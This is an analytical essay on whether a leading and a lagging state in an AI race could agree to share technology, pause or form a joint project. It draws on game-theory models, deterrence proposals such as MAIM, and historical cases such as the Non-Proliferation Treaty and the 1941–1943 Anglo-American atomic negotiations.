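In the example, the loser loses four times what the winner gains. If the two values are reversed, with τ at 4 and κ at 1, a gap of 2 is still the only one that allows a deal. The difference between winning and losing matters most.

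### How much each side has to see

The basic model assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions. In each, one state cannot see what the other is doing.

In the *hidden research* version, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. Profiting openly from its own discoveries would expose it, and so would an accident. For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, and a leader that foresees this never agrees to share. For others, such as when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely or damaging, the laggard stays honest without inspection. Some laggards would stay honest even if nobody could catch them, because they get the leader's older discoveries either way and save the cost of research.

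In the *hidden discoveries* version, the laggard can't tell when the leader has made a discovery, so the two agree that the leader will share one every K periods. If bad luck keeps the leader from making progress for long enough, the gap closes and the leader has nothing left to share. The laggard can't distinguish this from cheating, so the agreement ends. Such an agreement can work if discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately beneficial, and any one discovery is unlikely to produce transformative AI.

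Stafford and Trager report no version in which both sides are blind. They think large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that a rival would notice.

Monitoring appears more important in other models. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two developers may be willing to stop for good if the other does. If news of a stop travels too slowly, neither can count on the other to respond in time, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh study developers that hide new AI models until they deploy them. At intermediate levels of risk, both can keep to a safe pace only if the delay before deployment is short, because a long delay lets a developer that cheats build a bigger lead before the other reacts.

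A sharing pact needs less monitoring than a mutual slowdown because it requires less of the leader. The laggard has already conceded the race to transformative AI, so it loses little if the leader is secretly closer to it. But the pact is a weaker safety measure, because the laggard's programme stops causing accidents while the leader's continues at full speed. Stafford and Trager accept that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

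### Why payments can unravel when sharing does not

The leader could also pay the laggard to stop. A single large payment fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments avoid that problem, but they let the gap grow, since the leader keeps advancing and the laggard learns nothing.

Suppose a laggard would give up without being paid once it was five discoveries behind. The leader would stop paying at that point. At a gap of four, a laggard that expects the next discovery soon knows the payments are about to end, so it would rather race while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this and has no reason to pay at a gap of four. The same reasoning applies at three and at every smaller gap, so the deal fails at the start.

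Sharing technology avoids this because the gap stays the same. The laggard's threat to resume racing is as strong after ten discoveries as after one, so the leader has a lasting reason to comply.

Payments can still work if discoveries are rare, because even a leader one step from stopping its payments is likely to keep making them for a long time, and the laggard may be content to collect them. Stafford and Trager find cases where both sharing and payments work, and cases where only payments do. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off.

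They mention a third possibility, in which the leader lets the laggard use its AI without revealing how it works, much as MacAskill's plan would for friendly non-members. As with cash, the laggard would presumably fall further behind while it used the service.

### Other evidence for the two limits

Gan gives a different reason why near-equals find it hard to agree. In a mutual pause, each country needs time to respond if the other secretly resumes work. The less time it has, the more monitoring it needs, but each country will pay for only so much. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind, relies heavily on copying, and would need 12 months to catch a paused leader. A follower with the same lag but as much computing power as the leader, and no need to copy, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the two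 countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they could begin a pause.

If the two countries are level, one that cheats by advancing in secret takes the lead at once, so a pause is possible only if a short lead isn't decisive. With Gan's values, the lead needed to settle the race must be at least about seven months. If it is 12 months, the pause could last about a year. These results depend on chosen payoffs but not on the sharing of discoveries, so the difficulty of agreeing with a close rival isn't unique to Stafford and Trager's model.

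There is some statistical evidence for the upper limit. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a leader that can offer a laggard technology with both civilian and military uses. Better technology makes the laggard richer, which enlarges what the two might fight over, but it also lets the laggard arm. A very backward laggard puts all of its extra capacity into weapons. The leader therefore blocks the transfer when the technological distance is large and conflict is likely enough. It refuses any laggard less than an eighth as productive as itself if conflict is certain, the laggard can fully absorb the technology, and each side's share of the spoils equals its share of the arms.

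To test this, Camacho and colleagues measure technology transfer by the patents that inventors take out abroad, and conflict by sanctions, from 1995 to 2018. When there was conflict, leaders transferred less to laggards than other pairs of countries transferred to each other, especially when the distance between them was large. Patents are an imperfect substitute for the closely held knowledge at stake in an AI race.

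Their model has no lower limit because the leader asks for nothing in return, so the laggard always accepts the technology. Stafford and Trager's model has a lower limit because the laggard has to give up its own research.

A deal can also be harder to keep when the rivals know they are close to finishing. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2007) studies competing firms whose projects have a known number of stages. If the lagging firm never drops out, the firms have less and less reason to share as the project nears completion, because each shared result then has a greater effect on who gets a monopoly. If the laggard is likely to drop out, the incentive to share may grow instead. Stafford and Trager's pact can last because nobody ever knows that the end is close. An AI leader that knew it was only a few steps from finishing might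 stop sharing at a gap where it had always shared before.

### Was the Non-Proliferation Treaty this kind of bargain?

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could rise steeply within a decade. About 40 countries have since become able to build the bomb, but only nine have built it.

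By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many states without the bomb objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a weapon within ten years. The superpowers revised the draft, and the final text commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect. The nuclear powers made concessions because some states were close to a bomb, and most of the others accepted because they were not too close.

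Dane Swango argued in 2014 that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was not a trade of civilian technology for restraint. According to Swango, the United States did not consider itself committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and was willing to share technology with some states that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager, who report this objection, reply that the promise of civilian help was essential to winning over the states that had to give something up.

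Both sides can be right because they describe different parties. Swango himself notes that non-aligned states and allies of the superpowers refused to join unless they got something in return, which supports the claim that laggards demanded concessions. His objection is about what the leader meant to deliver. It matters for the model because sharing can secure restraint only if states that refuse restraint get less.

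In the early years, countries that stayed outside non-proliferation agreements often did not get less nuclear help. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided 21 tons of heavy water for it. India never joined the treaty, and it used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion. After that, as Stafford and Trager note, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. The bargain in the model therefore fits the period after 1974 better than the treaty's origins.

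India's reactor also shows that shared technology can help a laggard develop what it is supposed to give up. Stafford and Trager cite some studies that find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. One of these studies also finds that states in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, though states that didn't want the bomb would have found it easier to join.

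Stafford and Trager acknowledge that American security guarantees were an inducement alongside technology, and some of the most capable laggards, such as West Germany and Japan, were under American protection. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, emphasises the rewards and penalties that the United States could apply and the value that other countries placed on their relationship with it.

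Two features of the treaty fit the model badly. First, the leaders already had the bomb. Stafford and Trager treat this as a simplified version of their game in which the leader wins at once, but in their game all sharing ends when someone wins. Second, the nuclear powers also promised to pursue disarmament, but according to a 2006 article from the Council of American Ambassadors, they never really delivered it. Most of the other states stayed in the treaty anyway, whereas under a grim trigger they would have gone back to racing.

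The treaty is good evidence that laggards can ask for technology in exchange for restraint, but much weaker evidence that a deal is possible only at a middle-sized gap. To test the second claim, one would have to compare states at different distances from building a bomb and separate the effect of distance from that of alliances, which Stafford and Trager don't attempt.

### Why the window closes here but not in the baseline

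In the linear baseline, there is a division both sides would accept however large the lead, provided that racing adds some danger. Stafford and Trager's model also has a shared gain to divide at every gap. In the main example, the two states' combined payoff is higher under the pact than in the race by 12.5 at a gap of 1, by 14.5 at a gap of 2, and by about 17 when the gap is very large. Most of this gain comes from saved research costs and avoided accidents. A deal still fails at most gaps because the terms are fixed and nobody can enforce them.

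The gap has an upper limit because the states cannot bind themselves to keep sharing. If both could commit at the outset to the same one-for-one sharing, the leader would gain at every gap, by 16.6 when it was one ahead and by at least 6.7 however far ahead it was. The laggard would gain at every gap of 2 or more. The leader defects at a gap of 3 only because it chooses again after each discovery, when sharing means handing over something worth 9.

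Adjustable terms would also remove the upper limit on the gap, even without enforcement. If the laggard paid the leader 0.2 per period, a fifth of the cost of research, the leader would keep sharing at any gap, and a laggard three or more behind would still prefer the pact to a race. The payments wouldn't break down over time, because the gap would stay constant.

The lower limit is harder to remove. A laggard one discovery behind would need about 0.36 per period to stay in the pact, but a leader that had just made a discovery would pay no more than 0.29. Regular payments therefore can't make the deal possible. A binding contract could, because the leader would gain 16.6 by signing and the laggard needs only 4.1. With enforceable promises and adjustable payments, both limits disappear and the result is the same as in the baseline.

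A joint project would also change the terms by giving the laggard a share of transformative AI. This would help most when the gap is small, because a close laggard rejects the pact mainly to avoid certain defeat. With a gap of 1, the laggard would accept if it expected a joint project to cut its loss after the breakthrough from 4 per period to 3.5. The leader could give up about 0.38 per period for this without ending up worse off. The two might well agree, since in the example the loser loses far more than the winner gains.

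The savings from running one programme instead of two would carry over to a joint project, and so would the leader's fear of a close rival. But the laggard's threat to start racing again, which enforces the pact, might not. Under the pact, the laggard always stays the same distance behind and can resume racing. Once it has merged its programme into a joint one, it may have no separate laboratories or computing power to go back to, unless the terms let it keep some.

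## Can the leader be held to the terms once its lead has grown?

A joint project would run for years, and the leader could be far stronger halfway through than when it signed. Before giving up its own programme, the laggard has to compare racing now with what the leader will still have reason to give it later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes the same problem between states close to war. Both states would welcome a guarantee from the rising one, but they know it will be worthless once that state dominates.

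Powell works out when this commitment problem makes a deal impossible. In his model, two states repeatedly divide a stream of benefits, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can fight at any time, which destroys part of the stream but settles who gets the rest. For AI, racing takes the place of fighting, though the analogy is imperfect because a war in the model settles matters at once and a race takes years.

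### What a promise is worth to the laggard

Suppose the benefits of AI are worth 1 today and 9 later, and d is 0.2. The leader's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will be 0.95 if the laggard waits. Racing now is worth 10 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.2 to the laggard and 10 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8 to the leader, a total of 8, so racing wastes 2 of the 10 units. If a court could enforce the terms, the two might agree that the laggard gets 35% of everything. The laggard would then have 3.5 and the leader 6.5, and both would be better off than if they raced.

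No court can enforce the terms. In the later period, the leader can expect 9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 6.84 from racing but only 5.85 from its promised 65% of the 9 units, so it will demand new terms. If it concedes only the laggard's minimum share, the laggard gets 9 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.36. Even if the laggard has already had all of today's benefits, its total is only 1.36. It expects 3.2 from racing now, so it races instead of joining.

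Even if the leader made the most generous promise that anyone could believe, the laggard's total would fall just short of 3.2. Powell's test allows for such a promise, which is everything above what the rising side could get by fighting. Here that is 9 − 6.84 = 2.16, and adding today's benefits brings the laggard's total to 3.16.

According to Powell, a deal fails if the amount the rising side can take for itself grows by more than the agreement saves. The leader can take 4.8 now and 6.84 later, a rise of 2.04, and the agreement saves only 2, so the deal fails.

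Better information would not make this deal work, because both sides already know everything. Powell thinks explanations of war based on ignorance miss cases like this, such as Britain's decision to fight in 1939. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more certain of what he wanted, and it fought because it was unwilling to meet his demands. Inspections that settled a disagreement about the odds could likewise show the laggard that it should race while it still has a chance.

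### How much the lead can grow before the deal fails

The outcome depends on how high p rises and on how the leader uses its strength. In the table, the laggard receives all of today's benefits except in the row with a fixed split. The last column assumes that σ, the uncertainty about the lead, is 12 months, in which case the lead at signing is 3 months.

| What the leader does later | Highest later p at which the laggard still signs | Lead at that p |
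|---|---|---|
| Concedes only the laggard's minimum share | 0.69 | 6 months |
| Splits the gain from agreement evenly | 0.82 | 11 months |
| Keeps to one fixed split for both periods, as long as that beats racing | 0.85 | 12 months |
| Concedes everything above its own racing value | 0.94 | 19 months |

The commitment problem can arise even if the lead doesn't grow, because p also rises as the finish approaches.

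In the linear baseline, a larger lead moves the zone of agreement without narrowing it. This does no damage to a bargain that both sides carry out at once, but it can ruin one that has to last. In the example, the zone for the leader's share runs from 0.48 to 0.68 at signing and from 0.76 to 0.96 once the lead has grown. The two ranges don't overlap, so no single division suits both sides at both times.

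If nearly all the benefits lie in the future, as they probably do with AI, a deal fails once p rises by more than d ÷ (1 − d). That limit is 0.05 when d is 5%, 0.25 when d is 20%, and 0.5 when d is a third. Fear of the race therefore makes a leader's promises more credible, since a leader that breaks them runs the same risk. The effect weakens if the danger fades as the lead grows. With d = 0.4(1 − p), the assumption used earlier for close races, the laggard would expect 3.36 from racing now, but a leader at p = 0.95 could credibly offer it no more than 1.62. Even under Powell's generous test, the deal holds only up to p = 0.80.

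### The advantage of leaving first

Power can also shift because one side acts first. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage destroys deals through the same mechanism as a growing lead, since a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike.

In a joint project, leaving with the best model before the partner is ready is the equivalent of striking first. Suppose the leader's chance of winning the race that follows is 0.75 if it leaves first and 0.45 if the laggard does. With d at 0.2, the leader demands 60% to stay and the laggard demands 44%, which adds up to 104% of what there is to share. If the chances were 0.70 and 0.50, the demands would be 56% and 40%, leaving a narrow range of splits that both would accept. This problem doesn't depend on who is ahead, so it threatens a project between equals as much as one between a leader and a distant laggard.

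A related problem arises when states share a source of power, because each concession makes the other side stronger and able to ask for more. Powell finds that small steps are usually safe, since each shifts the odds only a little. A fight is guaranteed only if a single step shifts the odds by at least d ÷ (1 − d), and he considers a jump that large implausible for territory. Such a jump is easier to imagine with AI, where one file of model weights could be worth years of work. So two states merging their programmes would have reason to do it in stages.

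### Does pooling freeze the gap?

If the leader's growing power is the problem, the leader could agree to stop that growth. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proves that in a simple two-period model shifts in power never cause war if the states can bargain over the sources of their power as well as over the benefits. In the worked example, if the leader gave up enough capability to keep its chance of winning at 0.69, the laggard would barely be willing to sign, and the leader would get 6.8 units instead of 4.8.

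States have made such bargains. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, which was building the most powerful fleet in the world, scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones to end a naval race. In 1951 France, West Germany and their partners put their coal and steel industries under a joint High Authority, which could fine members for breaking the rules but had no force to stop them. Chadefaux argues that the arrangement worked because monitoring gave early warning and German industry could grow without alarming France. But West Germany had no army at the time, so the agreement was not the only thing restraining it.

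Chadefaux also lists conditions under which such bargaining fails, and several apply to AI. States can't transfer or give up knowledge and experience as they can ships. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, can't be divided, so no state can give up just the right amount. The same asset may also supply both wealth and power, so that a state must become poorer to become less threatening. A model that runs a country's laboratories and businesses would be such an asset. There is a reason to base the terms on computing capacity, because chips and data centres are easier to count and limit, and Chadefaux thinks that intangible strengths matter mostly in combination with material ones.

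A joint project goes further than limits on arms because it replaces two programmes with one. A promise to share after winning gives the laggard almost nothing to rely on. Once the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, it can break the promise without starting a race or risking a race disaster, so it can't credibly promise any share. In a joint project, neither side wins alone as long as the project holds together, so what matters is each side's chance of winning if it breaks up.

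The *break-up odds*, meaning the value of p after a break-up, depend on where the data centres are, who holds the weights, where the engineers go, and whether the laggard has kept any laboratories of its own. If everything is on the leader's soil, the leader can seize it, and p might be 0.95 even though the two sides were formally partners. The laggard would then be worse off than if it had never joined. MacAskill's proposals to put half the computing capacity outside the United States and to split the encrypted weights among the founders are ways to set these odds in advance.

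Those odds can also be too favourable to the laggard. Pooling shares the leader's discoveries, so it can itself shift a lot of power from the leader to the laggard. Suppose a leader has p = 0.84, which corresponds to a six-month lead when σ is six months. With the same benefits and the same d as before, it expects 6.72 from racing now. If a break-up would leave the two sides level, the laggard could later secure 9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 3.6. The leader could then count on at most 6.4, which is less than it expects from racing, so it would refuse to pool. A leader would accept level break-up odds only if its p at signing was 0.80 or less.

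Pooling therefore preserves the gap only if the project is designed to do so. The safest design keeps each side's odds of winning after a break-up close to its odds at signing, which is harder when the lead is large. Engineers who work side by side learn from each other, so the odds will probably drift towards even whatever the terms say. Two states that start nearly level lose little from this drift, but a leader far ahead may lose more from it than the project saves.

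### Growing in step

The states could also keep separate forces and let both grow at the same rate. In Forethought's paper on early agreements, Moorhouse suggests turning one large promise into a long series of small ones. Each side would watch the other, and if one grew too fast or grabbed too much, the other would retaliate. He gives three conditions for this to hold:

- Each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough.
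- Growth stays balanced, so that no single act of cheating can be decisive.
- Both sides are patient enough to care about future cooperation.

The second condition is another form of Powell's condition. If d is 0.2, neither side should be able to raise its chance of winning by more than about 0.25 in one step before the other responds.

Patience matters because retaliation comes later than the gain from cheating. Suppose cooperation is worth 0.1 more to a state than racing in every period. If the state values each period at 90% of the one before, future cooperation is worth 0.9 to it, and it won't cheat for a one-off gain smaller than that. If it values each period at half the one before, future cooperation is worth only 0.1. Chadefaux finds that unequal patience is dangerous too, because an impatient rising state won't make concessions now to reassure a patient declining one. He suspects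 that autocrats are generally more patient than elected leaders, which would make a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy the worst pairing. The United States and China would fit this pairing if the American lead grew, but he warns that nobody can observe a government's patience directly.

Arms control shows that the method can work when weapons are easy to count. US-Soviet nuclear arms treaties relied on satellites and on-site inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Moorhouse worries that AI may be different, because a state might secretly assemble the technology it needed to break away.

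Moorhouse suggests that AI could provide better enforcement. Each state could hand control of some of its forces to AI systems that would punish a breach even when doing so no longer served that state's interests, or install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the terms. The two states could also build a neutral force together, run by AI systems bound to the treaty. In the past, any enforcer strong enough to be credible was also the most valuable target to capture. He hopes tamper-proof AI control would remove the danger of capture.

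These devices would require each state to verify that the other's system did what its owner claimed, which may be as hard as verifying the capabilities themselves. They would also require both governments to trust AI with military force, even though doubts about controlling AI are one of the reasons for the deal. Moorhouse is "fairly unsure" whether an agreement with such high stakes is possible, though more hopeful than not.

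Enforcement has to be cheap as well as reliable. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight once if deterring its rival for ever would cost more. In a joint project, inspectors, guards and duplicate data centres would all add to the cost of cooperating, which narrows the range of terms both sides would accept.

### Holding the leader back by threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats instead of a treaty like Moorhouse's. It describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. Each state expects this, so none makes the bid.

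A threat like this acts on the growth of the lead, which Powell identifies as the source of the problem. Suppose that in the worked example a leader that tried to use its 0.95 chance would face an attack, and that a successful attack would return its chance to 0.6. The attack would need about a 29% chance of success to lower the leader's overall chance to 0.85, where a fixed split holds. If the leader instead conceded only the laggard's minimum share, the attack would need a 73% chance. A threat that is quite likely to fail can therefore support a deal with a leader that keeps to fixed terms, but not with one that bargains as hard as it can.

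Critics doubt that the threat would be even that reliable. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective: it is unclear which step in AI development would justify an attack, rivals can see little of each other's work, and a victim may struggle to identify its attacker or to retaliate. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that states could not monitor the red lines and might not believe the threats. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) contends that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

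*Against racing to AGI* is more sympathetic but expects deterrence to slow AI progress, not stop it for good. It also warns that the arrangement could become more dangerous if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, because the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. States will consider sabotage anyway, they argue, so it is sensible to make the standoff stable. This is a good reply to the objection that states wouldn't dare to attack, but it doesn't address the objection that they might not notice in time. That risk grows as a laggard falls further behind, since the leader can use its better AI to guard its projects.

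A joint project would make it easier for the laggard to see what the leader is doing, because the laggard's own engineers would be on site. The kill switches in MacAskill's plan would give each founder a similar power to disable the project, with much less risk of war. But the leader would have to agree to let its rival have one.

### Restraint without an enforcer

Rivals may sometimes hold back without a treaty or a threat of attack. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two competing firms sign no agreement, and the only penalty for going too fast is that the other firm may do the same. A firm *races* if it develops at full speed and *paces* if it keeps level with the rising safety threshold, which avoids any risk of disaster.

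What the firms do depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety advances at half of full speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. The results are then as follows:

- If the hazard is below 0.5, both firms race, and permanent pacing from a level start is not an equilibrium of the main model.
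- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both possible. Two level firms would each get a payoff of 0.40 from pacing and, at a hazard of 0.9, 0.34 from racing. But neither can reach the better outcome by slowing down alone.
- Above 1, pacing remains an equilibrium and racing at all times does not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never will.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that paces gives up less. If safety research advanced at 90% of full speed, the two boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

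When the firms are unequal, the follower races until it catches up. The leader either waits for it or keeps racing, depending partly on the size of the gap. Suppose the leader is exactly at the safety threshold, the hazard is 0.9, and the follower will pace once it has caught up. If the gap is 0.1 (the progress a firm makes at full speed in a tenth of a unit of time), waiting is worth 0.37 to the leader and racing forever is worth 0.34. Under the paper's formulas, waiting immediately is better than racing forever only if the gap is below about 0.29. Above that, the leader would have to hold back for too long before the follower joined it. A leader already far above the threshold keeps racing regardless of the gap.

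Restraint is harder when firms hide new capabilities until deployment, because a cheat can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. With the same profits and speeds as before and a constant hazard, the formulas give these limits:

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing holds | Lead a cheat could build in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None | None |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
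| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | Any | No limit |

The units are arbitrary and don't convert into months, but the pattern resembles Powell's. The more dangerous both sides believe racing is, the more unseen progress there can be before they stop holding back. Fudenberg and Koh recommend that firms commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, for instance through outside evaluators working inside the company. A joint project would further shorten the delay before each side learns of the other's progress, because both would work on the same unreleased models.

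Fudenberg and Koh only suggest extending their model to states, and restraint could be easier or harder for states than for the profit-maximising firms in the model. A disaster costs those firms only their future profits, whereas a government would presumably also count the harm to everyone else, which would make restraint easier. But a leading firm in the model can never win outright. Its profits grow with its lead, but its rival can always go on developing and retaliating. The model therefore assumes Moorhouse's second condition, that no act of cheating is decisive, and this is the condition most in doubt if the race is for a decisive strategic advantage.

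### Terms for a world that nobody has seen

A deal can fail even if the leader keeps its word, because the terms may no longer fit the circumstances. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* identifies three obstacles for parties who write an agreement before advanced AI exists and want it to apply afterwards. They may know all the possible outcomes but not which will occur. They may not know what the possible outcomes are. Or they may know what is coming but have no experience of it, like a traveller on the way to a country they have never visited.

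If the parties know all the possible outcomes, and there aren't too many, the terms can cover each one. For example, a project could set one division of profits for a slow transition and another for a fast one. But the terms can't specify what happens in an outcome nobody has thought of. Two states that agree to split "control and benefits" might later find that most of the value lies in something the treaty doesn't cover.

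O'Keefe proposes that the parties agree now to be bound by some decisions that they, or someone they appoint, will make later. Contracts do this by setting broad standards, such as a duty to use "best efforts", by obliging the parties to renegotiate in certain circumstances, or by sending disputes to an expert or an arbitrator. The terms fix who will decide and by what standard, but leave the decision until more is known.

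Treaty law offers a cruder way out, but a leader could hardly use it to leave a joint project on the ground that its lead had grown. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. The parties must also not have foreseen the change, and both sides would have foreseen a growing lead when they signed. The scholarship O'Keefe cites finds no court case in which a state has used this argument successfully, and no clear success in diplomacy.

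When one side is gaining power, flexible terms can hurt the other, because whatever the parties leave open will be settled when the leader is stronger. An arbitrator can't do much against a state that no longer needs the other's consent. Agreements that expire have the same problem. Using a random sample of treaties, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* finds that states are more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they face more uncertainty and dislike risk more. But if the deal in the worked example expired after the first period, the laggard would have to bargain again with a leader at p = 0.95. Even with all of today's benefits, it would end up with between 1.36 and 3.16 units, less than it expects from racing at the start.

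## Did past offers of joint projects fail or succeed as the gap changed?

The models differ on whether a growing lead only worsens the laggard's terms or eventually rules out any agreement. Three historical offers provide a rough test: Roosevelt's approach to Britain about an atomic bomb in 1941, the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and Kennedy's proposals to go to the moon with the Soviet Union. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, these offers concerned the prize itself.

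The British and American case is the most useful because the same two countries negotiated several times as the gap changed, first with Britain ahead and later with the United States ahead.

### Britain keeps its distance in 1941

In the spring of 1940 two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely powerful explosive. The Maud Committee, a group of senior British scientists, spent a year checking the idea and reported in July 1941 that a bomb might be ready by the end of 1943. By September the government had decided to build one. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes Britain as the first state to take that decision. American research was less urgent and less coherent. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, Roosevelt's chief scientific advisers, at first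 responded to the Maud report by asking "whether the whole business should be continued at all".

Neither government was certain that a bomb would work. British scientists saw a "reasonable chance" of producing one before the war ended, according to *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (1945). When Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, he stressed how uncertain everything was (OSTI, *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*). Two days later, Roosevelt wrote to Churchill proposing that they "correspond or converse" about the Maud Committee's subject, and added that the two countries might coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly (International Churchill Society, 2013).

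If deals depend on a small gap and an uncertain outcome, conditions at this point favoured one. The two countries were also friendly, and both feared a German bomb. But Churchill didn't reply until December, when he expressed only a general willingness to collaborate, and the two programmes stayed separate.

Brown's explanation is that the British thought they were ahead in the science, and that imperial habits of mind kept them from seeing the economics. The two sides' estimates of who led conflicted, though they could have agreed on every fact about the research. Britain knew more about how to make a bomb, but the United States was better able to build the enormous factories it required, and the Maud Committee itself had concluded that the full-scale plants would have to be in America. Who led in 1941 depended on whether scientific knowledge or industrial capacity would decide the race,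 and the British government wrongly judged that it would be knowledge.

Britain had other reasons to hesitate. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, warned him that whoever owned a plant for separating uranium could "dictate terms to the rest of the world". Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to be completely at his mercy, so he would not press the Americans to do the work. This is an example of the commitment problem between friendly countries. British officials also worried about American security, though a Soviet agent had already passed on a copy of the Maud report from the British side. They also worried that Britain would be left to face the Soviet Union alone if the United States withdrew from Europe after the war.

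These fears were real, but they can't be the whole explanation, because within two years Britain was asking to become far more dependent on the United States than Roosevelt's offer would have made it. By then, Britain had changed its view of what it could do alone.

### The asset dwindles

Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot separation plant, while American spending rose steeply after Pearl Harbor. On 30 July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". He wrote that Britain could still make a real contribution to a merger but would soon have little or nothing to offer.

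In Powell's model, a state that expects to weaken may fight while it still can. Anderson also expected Britain's position to weaken, but the equivalent of fighting was a solo programme that Britain could not afford. His only option was to seek a deal before that position weakened further. In August he sent the Americans written proposals for cooperation that went beyond exchanging information. They put the question off, probably because they no longer expected Britain to contribute much, according to Atomic Archive's *The British Mission*.

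By December the Americans had worked out how little they needed their ally. In a letter published by Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, Conant argued that allies had one reason to share military secrets, which was to win the present war. Britain had no plans to manufacture bomb material during the war, so telling it how to do so would not help. The committee that ran the project repeated much of this reasoning the next day in a document now in the National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). It considered three policies:

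- Stop all exchange of information.
- Exchange everything, including staff and production methods.
- Exchange only what the recipient could use during the war.

The committee recommended the last of these, after estimating how much each British or Canadian countermove would hurt the project. Losing access to British work on one method of separating uranium would hinder it somewhat. Canada might withhold the heavy water (needed for one type of reactor) from a plant in British Columbia, but that plant would make only half a ton a month, and the Americans planned to produce about two and a half tons a month themselves by January 1944. The committee was less sure about uranium ore.

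The United States also had little reason to worry about losing Canadian ore. Villa, in *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943*, calculates from the archives that by December 1943 the Belgian Congo had produced 6,500 tons, Colorado 2,000 tons and Canada 690 tons. Cutting off all Canadian deliveries would have affected at most 10 to 15% of American supplies. Canada could not simply take over the heavy-water plant, because the Americans held the patents and specifications. In the bargaining model, this means the laggard's threats hardly lowered the smallest share the leader would accept.

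Roosevelt approved the restrictions at the end of December. Early in 1943 the Americans stopped sharing information about plutonium, bomb design, heavy-water production and one of the main isotope-separation methods. Britain retaliated by refusing to send scientists, and the exchange collapsed. In a telegram of 16 February, Churchill (1943) complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, that the Americans were asking about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". The Office of the Historian's *List of papers* shows that he asked again on 27 February and 20 March. In April Hopkins (1943) promised the British foreign secretary a full answer within days, but presumably never sent one. Delay favoured the side that was ahead, so Washington lost little by not replying.

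Meanwhile, British officials estimated what it would take to proceed without the Americans. A separation plant alone might cost £50 million. A full programme would take about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and would probably produce nothing in time for the war in Europe. The officials agreed unanimously that Britain should approach the Americans again before attempting it.

### Why Roosevelt signed anyway

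Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. The text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) opens by stating that pooling would be faster, that duplicating large plants would waste resources, and that "a far greater expense has fallen upon the United States". The main terms were:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or pass information to third parties without that consent.
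- The American president would decide what industrial and commercial benefits Britain could have after the war.
- A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would oversee the work.
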